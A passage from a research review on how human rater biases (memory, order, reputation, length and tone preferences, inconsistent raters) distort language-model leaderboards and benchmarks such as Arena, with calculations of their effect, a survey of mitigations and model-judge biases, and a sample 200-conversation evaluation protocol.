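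Even a small drift can favour one system if the order isn't random. Suppose raters see 25 replies from one chatbot and then 25 from another, and are equally strict with both at any given point in the session. At the rate of drift in this study, the second chatbot would seem about 2.3 percentage points less offensive just because it came later.

### Seeing the same item twice

Researchers sometimes need the same person to judge an item twice, either to compare two conditions or to check the person's consistency. A rater who remembers the item may repeat the earlier judgement. Medical researchers have long worried about this because they often test a new kind of scan by having the same doctors read each case in both the old and the new form. The researchers leave a gap between the readings, called a washout period, to let the memory fade.

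Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments in radiology. Memory could have affected 68 of them. Of these, 46 had a washout period between viewings (median 14 days), six had none, and for 16 this was not reported. Twenty-two experiments used counterbalancing, in which half the readers start with one kind of image and half with the other, so that any benefit from memory helps both kinds equally. But in 15 experiments, at least one kind of image was in the same position for every reader, which could favour the kind that came later.

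Pathologists who compare glass slides with digital images also vary in how long they wait between the two. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* found gaps from seven days to two years across 45 studies, 13 of which reported no gap. The College of American Pathologists recommends about two weeks, and *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* followed that advice. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, radiologists saw the same brain scans again after more than six months. *Validation of digital microscopy* notes that researchers may have to shorten such long gaps to finish a study in reasonable time.

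According to Haygood and colleagues, earlier studies found that radiologists recognised images they had seen before slightly better than chance after a few minutes to a few days, and that a gap of 50 days was enough to eliminate conscious memory of them. In studies of non-medical pictures, recognition also dropped sharply over the first month, but people who still remembered a picture after a month might remember it a year later.

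Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) found stronger recognition in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*. They had 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays without warning them about a memory test. After a median gap of 35 hours, the radiologists saw new X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six patients they had not seen before. They said they remembered half of the repeat patients, but also a fifth of the new ones. If they guessed equally often in both groups, they truly recognised about 37% of the repeat patients. They might have recognised more if the images had been identical.

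Most of this evidence is only about whether doctors recognise a case they have seen before. It doesn't show how often remembering a case changed their reading, so it can't tell us whether a two-week gap gives different results from a two-day gap. The need for a gap may also depend on the task. *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms* argues that a washout period is necessary when doctors look for disease but may not be when they rate image quality. Remembering where a tumour was helps a doctor more than remembering that an image was blurred. Even so, the readers in that study grew to dislike one type of image as they went on, so their standards were not stable.

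None of these studies tested memory for text. A rater might remember a funny or shocking answer much longer than a chest X-ray, and forget a routine answer within minutes. A benchmark maker who copies medicine's convention of a two-week gap therefore has no evidence that it is the right length for model answers.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

The recommender experiment in which 65% of users changed a rating suggests that people are quite inconsistent. Results vary widely among studies that repeated ratings of language data, partly because the studies used different tasks and statistics.

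In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model answers were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The paper calls this high stability, but with so few cases, the true rate for overall similarity could plausibly be between about 47% and 82%.

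Choices between two options may be more stable. Raters in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) compared lists of causes and effects taken from a text, and when they repeated a comparison, they made the same choice 90.5% of the time. They had detailed rules for picking a winner, which would have helped. The figure could come from as few as 21 repeated comparisons, with the same choice in 19 of them.

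Raters can stay consistent over longer gaps. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four undergraduates scored the same written answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of scores agreed at 0.82 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The undergraduates were less consistent, and the plausible range for the least consistent was 0.46 to 0.68. The instructor was probably applying a stable standard, because ten weeks should have been long enough to forget most of the earlier scores.

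The lowest figures come from *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42, but the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.68. The annotators had come to share a standard that neither had applied the first time. They had originally disagreed by more than 50 points on many of these texts, so the correlations are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts.

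Self-consistency can be converted into an error rate and compared with Wu's experiment. If a rater picks the wrong answer at random with probability e, two attempts at the same comparison will match with probability

1 − 2e(1 − e).

If errors are equally likely on every pair, a rater who repeats 90.5% of choices would be wrong about 5% of the time, well below the 16% of swapped labels that halved the smaller reward model's signal. A rater with a 16% error rate would repeat only about 73% of choices. But raters are probably less consistent on close pairs, where swapped labels did the most damage.

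It also assumes that the two attempts are independent, which is doubtful when raters see the same item again after a short gap. Suppose a rater would repeat 70% of choices if they had no memory of the first attempt, but remembers and copies the earlier choice on 30% of pairs. Measured consistency would then be 79%. The translation data that Mathur and colleagues studied had this risk, because workers scored ten translations twice within one 100-item batch, and the organisers used the match between those scores to decide which workers were reliable.

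## How far can rater bias move a leaderboard or a benchmark ranking?

A bias that decides one vote in twenty could move a model past ten others near the top of Arena's leaderboard, because the leading models' scores are so close. The same bias would hardly change the ranks near the bottom, where the gaps are wider, and a bias that helps every model equally changes no ranks. The size of the biases on real leaderboards is harder to estimate. Arena's adjustment for writing style moves some models by about 50 places, but nobody knows how much of that movement corrects a bias and how much removes credit for real quality.

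### From votes to points

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. Each model gets a score R. On the usual 400-point scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. This is the reward-model formula in different units, and a program fits the scores to the votes in the same way. One unit on the reward-model scale equals about 174 points, so the bias of 0.3 in the earlier example would be 52 points.

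Now suppose that a share b of the votes in model B's battles goes to B whatever the answers are like, perhaps because some voters recognise it and admire the company that made it. The remaining votes depend on quality, and B wins a share p of those. Its recorded win rate is

p′ = (1 − b)p + b.

If B is exactly as good as its opponent, p is 0.5. With b at 5%, p′ is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, or 52.5%. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives

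false lead = 400 × log₁₀(0.525 / 0.475) ≈ 17 points.

The last column of the table shows roughly how many votes it takes for the 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie, at which point the false lead looks real.

| Share of votes that always go to B | B's win rate against an equal | False lead in points | Votes before the lead looks real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 | 38,000 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 | 9,600 |
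| 5% | 52.5% | 17 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 | 400 |

With 100 votes, the interval around the 17-point lead would be about 68 points either side, too wide to show that either model is better. With 10,000 votes, it would be about 7 points either side, so it would run from roughly 10 to 24 and exclude the true value of zero. A million votes would narrow it to less than a point either side, but it would still be centered on 17.

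The false lead can be larger or smaller than 17 points, because a fixed share of votes helps a model most against stronger opponents. If B would otherwise win 10% of its battles with a much stronger model, the extra votes raise this to 14.5%, adding about 73 points. Against a much weaker model that B would otherwise beat 90% of the time, they add only about 10 points.

The 5% is a share of votes, not voters, and Arena lets people vote as often as they like, so a few very active people could supply it. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) examined four crowdsourced datasets and found that in two of them, workers who labelled more items tended to be less accurate, with correlations of about −0.38. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.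 That should catch people who vote arbitrarily, but it will probably miss someone who votes sensibly most of the time and favours one company when the answers are close.

### Seventeen points on a real leaderboard

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking, with 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place. The models from 5th to 15th place were within 14 points of one another, so an extra 17 points would have lifted the model in 15th place to 5th. A 2% share of automatic votes could have erased the lead at the top.

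How many places a model gains from extra points depends on how close together the scores are. In a late October version of Arena's list without the style adjustment, the 100th model had 1,428 points and the 300th had 1,237. An extra 17 points would have moved the 100th model up about 35 places and the 300th up three.

Arena publishes a "rank spread" with each rank, running from the best to the worst rank the model could plausibly have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above this model's interval. The worst rank is the number of models, including this one, whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval. This is a cautious way to handle sampling error, and it keeps readers from taking a two-point lead too seriously. But the intervals account only for sampling error, so a consistent bias doesn't widen them.

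### What anonymous battles prevent

Arena hides the names of the two models in a battle until after the vote, and its ranking excludes votes from people who already know the names. This removes the most direct way for a model's reputation to affect its score, as when a landing page changed people's opinion of a chatbot before they had used it.

Some voters ask the anonymous models who they are. Arena uses a language model to find and discard these conversations, which removes less than 4% of votes. Another filter limits how often the most common prompts can count, and removes around 10%. When Arena began to apply its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed, so the votes it had previously missed probably had little effect. However, neither filter can detect voters who recognise a model by its writing style.

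Voters can also be biased without knowing or guessing the models' names. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies.

If Arena assigns the two sides at random, the preference for the left-hand answer helps every model about equally. The preference for the same organisation is more worrying, because people choose which model to chat with, and a company with many regular users would benefit more often. Voters may have got used to one company's style, or a related model's answer may really have fit better with what came before. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry equation to keep the effect out of the models' scores. Its announcement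 doesn't give the size of either bias.

Anonymity also doesn't remove bias from length, formatting or tone. Arena used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot for insults.

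These are raw win rates, so they don't show that cheerfulness alone adds 100 points. The models that write cheerfully may also be better, or people may ask for cheerful answers. When Arena adjusted its scores for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

### How the style adjustment works

The adjustment for length and formatting dates from August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site at the time, published the method. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as an ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation with extra terms. In simplified form,

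log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B).

The style terms cover an answer's length and how many headings, bold passages and lists it has. For length, the program divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

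The program estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. It can separate the two because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If models tend to do better in the battles where they wrote more, the program counts the difference as an effect of length.

Suppose γ for length is 0.5, and a model typically writes 600 tokens where an equally good rival writes 400. The style difference is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the log-odds that the longer-winded model wins. That gives it a false lead of about 17 points, the same as in the earlier example, although no voter here is loyal to either company. The adjustment would subtract this lead.

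Li and colleagues found that response length had the largest effect and formatting had much smaller ones. After they adjusted for both, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The adjustment still changes ranks a good deal, as the table shows for four older models. The first column of ranks is from the October list without the adjustment, and the second is from Arena's standard list in November.

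| Model | Rank without style adjustment | Rank with style adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 95 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 98 | 101 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 125 | 96 |
| o3 | 141 | 119 |

New models will have pushed older ones down a few places in the almost four weeks between the lists, but that can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro fell so far while two OpenAI models rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.5 by 41 points without the adjustment, enough for an expected win rate of 56%, but ranked next to it once the adjustment was applied. In a version of the list that leaves out ties, Arena ranked GPT-4.5 81st and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91st, though their confidence intervals overlapped.

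Arena's published uncertainty did not cover a change this large. On the unadjusted list, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank spread of 38 to 50, far from 95. Its score there was based on more than 125,000 votes, with an interval of only ±2 points. The choice of what to adjust for mattered much more than the number of votes.

### Why the adjustment can remove real quality

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have deserved some or all of the 41 points. Suppose voters don't care about length but like complete answers, which are usually longer. The calculation will then attribute those answers' wins to length, and a model that earns its votes by being thorough will lose points it deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which may be both longer and better.

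The adjustment can also remove too little. None of its four terms measures how confident an answer sounds, so a model that presents guesses as facts would keep whatever advantage this gives it, unless confident answers are also longer or more heavily formatted. The adjustment also uses a single figure for the effect of length, whether the extra length is padding or useful detail. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on its search leaderboard differently and left that leaderboard unadjusted while it studied the difference.

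The right list depends partly on what the reader wants to know. The unadjusted list is the better guide to which answers people prefer, including their length and layout, which someone choosing a chatbot for a product may want to know. The adjusted list estimates who would win if the answers had similar lengths and formatting, which is closer to a comparison of their content but is not a measure of correctness. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) from Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, describes an adjustment for loading time as well as length and formatting. A model's speed shouldn't affect a ranking of what it wrote, though users have good reason to like a fast model.

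### When a different panel writes the answer key

On benchmarks with fixed answers, rater bias affects the ranking through the answer key. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences are not stable opinions. They tested how much inconsistent raters affect the harm labels in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. According to their summary, leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

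The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half of that, or 6.6 points.

The reversed verdicts come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. It isn't clear how the 18.6% relates to these counts. It could be the 17 reversals out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 out of about 150. In the second case, leaving out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

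The measure of consistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so a rater who carefully distinguished between them could look inconsistent. Some ratings are still hard to defend. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. In another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

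The inconsistent raters found the prompts less harmful on average, so their errors, if they are errors, did not cancel out. A panel with more of these raters would produce a more permissive answer key. The study doesn't establish which half was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting such raters would produce better reward models.

They did not score any models against the two sets of labels, but the largest possible effect can be calculated. Suppose a benchmark asks models to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and 11% of the labels in its key are reversed. A reversed label changes the gap between two models only if they gave different answers, because one then loses credit for the prompt and the other gains it. The gap can change by up to 22 percentage points if the models disagreed on every affected prompt and the stricter model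 was right each time under one of the keys. If they disagreed on only a tenth of those prompts, it can change by 2.2 points at most.

Carsten Eickhoff made an early attempt to measure such problems in a 2018 study of crowdworkers and several cognitive biases, including the bandwagon effect, the tendency to choose what other people seem to have chosen. According to Ueda and colleagues, the study found that poor task design made the workers less accurate. Less accurate labels can change a ranking, but they don't always. If the bandwagon effect leads workers to mislabel items that all the systems handle alike, every system's score changes by the same amount. The ranking is more likely to change when the popular wrong answer is also one system's answer. For example, when reviewers left a parser's mistakes in the answer key, each parser scored highest on the key made from its own output.

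### When the order survives

Voters who choose at random add noise and shrink the gaps between models. If 10% of votes are random, a model that wins a fraction p of the other votes has a recorded win rate of 0.9p + 0.05. A true lead of 100 Elo points then appears as a lead of about 90, and the order stays the same. A preference for long answers would also not change the order if all the models wrote answers of the same length.

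The order can survive a bias towards one model as well, provided that the true gap is wide enough. The formula for p′ gives the share of votes needed to bring a weaker model level with a stronger one:

b = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the weaker model's win rate on quality. If it is 18 points behind, 5% of the votes are enough. At 50 points behind it needs about 12.5%, and at 100 points about 22%. A claim that one model is better than another 100 points below it could therefore withstand a good deal of bias, while a claim about who is first and who is second often could not.

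Close rankings are most at risk from a bias toward a trait that varies between models, such as response length. Developers can also make the problem worse unintentionally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated private testing on Arena, where companies tried out models under code names and some published only selected scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with an interval of 7 points either side of its score, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average through luck alone. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the public release, which should remove the effect of luck. But if the winning version also had the tone that voters like best, it will keep that advantage in the new votes.

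Voter biases can now spread beyond the votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced a second kind of ranking, which, according to its *Product Changelog*, uses reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. Unlike the randomly swapped labels in the earlier experiment, a consistent taste for long or cheerful answers would favour particular models, and a reward model that had learned this taste would apply it even to new models that no one has voted on. If the two rankings agree, it may be partly because both reflect the same taste.

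## Which study designs reduce these biases, and at what cost?

The remedies with the best evidence remove a source of bias from what the rater sees, such as the model's name, its suggested answer, or a fixed order that always favours the same system. Most of these remedies are inexpensive. There is weaker evidence that telling raters to be careful helps. No design removes a preference that nearly all raters share, such as one for long answers, unless researchers suspect it and measure it.

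### Hiding names and suggestions

Hiding a model's name targets the expectation effect, because raters can't be influenced by a label they don't see. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, where people did see labels, swapping them moved GPT-4's share of the choices by almost 14 percentage points. Removing the names takes almost no effort. Elangovan and colleagues add that "model A" should not refer to the same model throughout a study, because raters can then form an opinion of "A" after a few items and apply it to the rest.

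Blinding fails when raters can recognise a model by its style. Stripping out the formatting would hide more but also remove something that users notice and may want. It is easier to ask raters, after their last item, which model they think wrote each answer. If they do no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain the result. The votes may still be fair if they do better, because a rater can recognise a model without favouring it.

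Asking raters to record their own answer before they see a suggestion is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias, but there is little evidence that it keeps the suggestion from biasing their final answer. In the experiment on web research, every participant gave an initial answer on a slider before reading GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. It might have risen more without this step, but the experiment had no group that skipped it. The step does provide a label that the model has not influenced, which a benchmark maker can put in the answer key. However, raters still have to do most of the work that the suggestions were meant to save.

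The evidence is much stronger for keeping the scored model's output out of the answer key. In the parser and vaccination experiments, the same output scored much lower when people wrote the labels unaided. But labeling from scratch took the Czech annotators almost 1.7 times as long. Giving annotators suggestions from a model outside the comparison would only partly help, since each parser also gained from labels based on its rival's output.

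A benchmark maker who can't afford to have every item labeled from scratch can still have a control group label a random sample that way. Suppose reviewers correct a model's labels for 5,000 items, and other people label 400 of these without seeing the model's suggestions. On those 400 items, the model scores 88% against the corrected labels and 80% against the unaided ones. The second score has a standard error of two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the gap may come from things the unaided people overlooked. An expert could check this by judging the items where the two sets of labels disagree, without knowing which group produced which label.

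When raters see suggestions, rejecting one should take no more effort than accepting it, because Beck and colleagues found that the extra work discouraged corrections. A second person could type in the corrections, but this would take up that person's time. Beck and colleagues also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task, so that the questions would be less likely to influence the work. A benchmark maker could use such a survey to avoid hiring only AI enthusiasts. Hiring only sceptics would also be risky. In the study, sceptics caught more errors in figures that anyone could check against a table, but they might mark down good AI writing.

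### Shuffling the order

Randomising the order of items is meant to counter raters' preference for one side of the screen and the influence of one item on the next. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a human study in which the same side won in about 20% of pairs, whichever answer was on it. Somebody choosing at random would favour a given side in this way 25% of the time, so some of this was probably indecision.

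Showing each model on the left in half of the comparisons removes nearly all of the harm that position bias does to a ranking. Suppose model A leads by 0.2 on the reward-model scale, and the left-hand answer gets a bonus of 0.5. A wins 66.8% of comparisons if it is always on the left and 42.6% if it is always on the right. If it is on each side half the time, it wins 54.7%, almost the same as the 55.0% it would win with no bonus.

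In a small study, showing A first in exactly half of the pairs is better than tossing a coin for each pair. With 100 comparisons, a coin would produce a split of 60 to 40 or worse about 6% of the time, which would change A's win rate by more than two points. Each rater also needs to see the items in a different order. When 15 workers scored translations in the same order, averaging their scores removed only about a third of the sequence effect. Both steps need only a few lines of code.

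### Narrower questions

Having raters score each reply as it arrives is meant to reduce forgetting and the extra weight they give to the end of a conversation. It interrupts the conversation, and the experiments with chatbots gave mixed results. None showed that it removes a peak-end effect, so the case for it rests mostly on the general reasoning that a rater who has just read a reply has less to remember.

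Having raters label concrete errors is meant to reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the judgement of each quality. Elangovan and colleagues are most worried about fluency, because text that is easy to read tends to seem true. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts. If a summary gives a drug's dose, its main side effect and the people who should avoid it, the rater checks three statements instead of rating the summary's accuracy from 1 to 5. In their sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, nine had used impression scales for factual correctness or completeness.

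This advice rests mainly on psychology and on evidence that raters answer simpler questions more consistently, which doesn't prove that their answers are less biased. The method also misses some qualities of the text, because a list of facts can't show whether the text is coherent. In the comparison of chatbot ratings, it took about five times as long as a single overall rating.

Some questions can be answered by measuring people's performance instead of asking for their opinions. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, although they had worked faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level version. If a model is supposed to help people write emails, a benchmark can measure how long they take. But this requires building a working email tool first, and a badly designed tool could hide a good model's advantage.

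### Asking twice

Showing raters some items twice measures how consistent they are, although nobody knows how long to wait before repeating an item. Repeating a tenth of the items raises the cost of rating by about a tenth.

Elangovan and colleagues suggest cleaning up repeated ratings with a method from recommender systems. The method discards a pair of ratings that differ too much and otherwise keeps the milder one. This caution makes sense when an extreme rating could lead to a bad recommendation, but it isn't a good way to compare models because it can shrink the differences a benchmark maker usually wants to see. Suppose a rater gives a good answer 5 and then 4, and a bad answer 1 and then 2. The averages, 4.5 and 1.5, are three points apart, while the milder ratings, 4 and 2, are only two points apart.

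Repeats reveal noise and not bias. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will look perfectly consistent.

### Warnings about bias

Warnings are attractive because they take only one sentence to add. Researchers need a measure of the bias to know whether they work. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed comparing workers' own opinions on a topic with the labels they give. The same team later tried two changes to crowdworkers' instructions: an awareness reminder, which tells workers about their possible bias before they answer, and social projection, which asks them to choose the label they think most other workers would choose.

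Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested both methods on model judges. Social projection worked poorly, which they describe as inconsistent with the results for people. This implies that it had helped people, but they don't report by how much, so it is hard to estimate how much it would help human raters.

Warning GPT-3.5 about its biases greatly reduced one bias but had little effect on two others. The researchers told it that most people preferred one of two answers, then repeated the comparison with the claim attached to the other answer. It followed the claim both times in 52% of pairs, and a warning about this bias cut that to 26%. But a warning about order hardly changed how often it chose the first answer in both orders (20% before, 19% after), and after a warning about length it chose the longer answer slightly more often (62% of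 the time, up from 60%).

When the prompt stated what the majority preferred, social projection raised the rate of following that claim to 96%. This isn't surprising, because the prompt then asked for the majority's answer. People who know a model's reputation could make the same mistake, because they might use it to predict other people's votes. Social projection also changes what the benchmark measures, from raters' own preferences to their guesses about other people's.

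Other attempts to steer people have also had disappointing results. GPT-4's advice on how to check its answers did not make researchers more accurate, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect on people who reviewed suggested figures. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) studied interfaces that obscure some search results to steer people away from pages that confirm their views. They concluded that the benefits were unclear and the risks were real, and they preferred to strengthen people's own skills. A reminder does little harm, but benchmark makers shouldn't rely on it. A reminder also has to name the bias, so it can't help with one that nobody has thought of.

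### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Statistical models like the one behind Arena's style adjustment can remove some errors after the ratings are collected, including differences in strictness among raters and a preference for one side. The software is free, but every correction depends on an assumption about which differences are errors.

Ueda and colleagues developed a correction for panels in which a few people provide most of the labels. It gives less weight to labels from people who answer often. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where frequent workers were less accurate, the correction raised the accuracy of majority voting from 76.9% to 80.9% with two labels per item, but by about one point at most with eight. It brought no gain on a sentiment task, where frequent workers were about as accurate as the others. In simulations, it made the labels worse when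 the busiest workers were the most accurate. A benchmark maker can't tell which case applies without already having some correct labels.

Corrections of this kind also can't remove a change that affects all the raters together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might cause one. If raters spend weeks reading distressing material, they may start to prefer replies that offer immediate and intense emotional support. The recorded preference is then an average over the raters' states:

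recorded preference = Σ (share of labels given in a state × preference in that state).

Suppose rested raters choose the more emotional reply half the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from strained raters, the emotional reply wins 54% overall, however many people take part. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors resemble one another, which reduces the value of a large panel. By a standard formula, 100 raters whose errors correlate at only 0.05 are worth about 17 independent ones:

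100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 17.

The paper sets out five predictions and a pilot study to test this hypothesis, but it has no results yet. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot replies. Testing some of the predictions would require data that only AI companies have. Still, a benchmark maker could record at little expense when each rater worked, when they took breaks and what they had just read. These records would also help detect ordinary tiredness.

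### Checklists and what evaluations report

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues adapted a list of questions for business decisions into 12 questions for people who design rating tasks. Two of them are whether workers could have preconceived notions about the items and whether workers can see other people's judgements. The questions take little time to answer and are meant to help the designer notice problems before paying anyone.

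The team tried the checklist on a task in which crowdworkers judged how strongly search results supported or opposed a position, such as keeping zoos. In a pilot with 109 workers, the workers' own opinions correlated with their average label at 0.27, and their first label correlated with the average of their later ones at 0.31. The team read these as signs of confirmation bias and anchoring. They then removed ambiguous search results, hired workers with better records, and covered nine topics instead of two. In the new study of 56 workers, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.04, and agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

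That is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test. The team changed the items, the workers and the topics together, so we can't tell which change helped. The second correlation is also a doubtful measure of anchoring, because a worker who reads every page as slightly more supportive than others do would produce it even if the first item had no influence. With 56 workers, the measured correlation of 0.04 is still compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.3. Removing ambiguous items makes the benchmark's labels cleaner, but the benchmark no longer tests models on such items.

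Published studies often leave out details readers need to judge these risks. Draws and colleagues examined 27 papers from a leading crowdsourcing conference and found that only eight even partly considered cognitive biases. In 16 of the 27, the task description was not enough to rule out confirmation bias. Surveys cited by Elangovan and colleagues found that 18% of papers with human evaluations reported agreement between raters and fewer than 3% described the raters. These figures don't cover blinding, item order or the wording of instructions, so it is unclear how often evaluations disclose those. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) offers a checklist for reporting such details.

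A single agreement figure can also mislead, and reporting both Krippendorff's alpha and simple percentage agreement takes one more line. In an example that Elangovan and colleagues constructed with 18 labels, changing one label lowered alpha from 0.70 to 0.24, but percentage agreement fell only from 94% to 89%.

### Replacing people with model judges

Model judges have biases of their own, although they don't tire and can reread a whole conversation in seconds. In 2023, Koo and colleagues had 16 models compare one another's answers. Most of those with enough usable results tended to favour answers in one position, and 11 chose the answer falsely described as the majority's preference in more than 70% of comparisons. People did so in 47%. GPT-4 never did, but it ranked its own answers higher in 78% of comparisons, although some of those answers were probably better. On a scale from 0 to 1,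 the overlap between the judges' rankings of the models and people's rankings was 0.44, compared with 0.54 among people.

These results are now out of date, and they weren't very stable even then. When Sumita and colleagues ran much the same test a year later, GPT-4 followed the false majority in 21% of pairs, compared with none in the earlier test. Its choice depended on position in about 15% of pairs.

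Order bias is the easiest of these to deal with, however large it is in current judges. The benchmark maker runs each comparison in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties, which only doubles the computation.

Self-preference is harder to reduce, because it persists even when the names are hidden. In the 2026 study of medical questions, blinded judges still ranked their own answers more than a full place too high. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) offers a possible reason. GPT-4 gave higher marks to summaries with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict, and the link was much stronger than in experts' marks. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own. Using a judge from another company helps only if the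 two companies' models favour different kinds of writing. Length bias also remains a problem, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still showed it.

A judge's earlier scores can also anchor its later ones. When GPT-4 scored a summary's coherence and then its factual consistency in the same reply, the two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. Asking for each score in a separate request avoids this but multiplies the number of requests.

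Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. Elangovan and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the human ratings need checking too. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and pick the better answer in 80, but pick a longer, worse one in the other 20. A judge with the same bias toward length would agree with them on all 100 pairs, while a judge that is always right would agree on only 80. A developer who chose between the judges by their agreement with people would therefore keep the biased one.

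Better checks use answers of known quality. A developer can take two identical answers, add a factual error or empty padding to one, and see which the judge prefers. The same pairs can test human raters. They only test for faults the developer thought to add, but they can show when human raters and the judge make the same mistake, which an agreement score can't.

### A protocol for 200 conversations

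Suppose a company wants to know whether chat model A or B is better at helping people with everyday tasks, and it can pay for 200 conversations. It writes 100 scenarios, such as repairing a spreadsheet formula, and assigns each one to two people, one using A and the other using B. Each of the 50 participants works through four scenarios. Half use the models in the order A, B, B, A, and the other half in the order B, A, A, B.

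| Who | What they see | When and what they judge | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 participants | One unnamed model in a plain window, for up to eight turns | One click after each reply (helpful or not); at the end, whether the task is done and a score from 1 to 5 | Nothing |
| 12 comparison raters | Both full transcripts for a scenario, unnamed, with A on the left in half the cases | After reading both, which model did the task better | 3 of each rater's 25 pairs, two weeks later, with the sides reversed |
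| 8 error labellers | One unnamed transcript at a time, with no suggested labels | For each reply, whether it contains a false claim, contradicts an earlier reply or ignores a request | 40 transcripts go to a second labeller |

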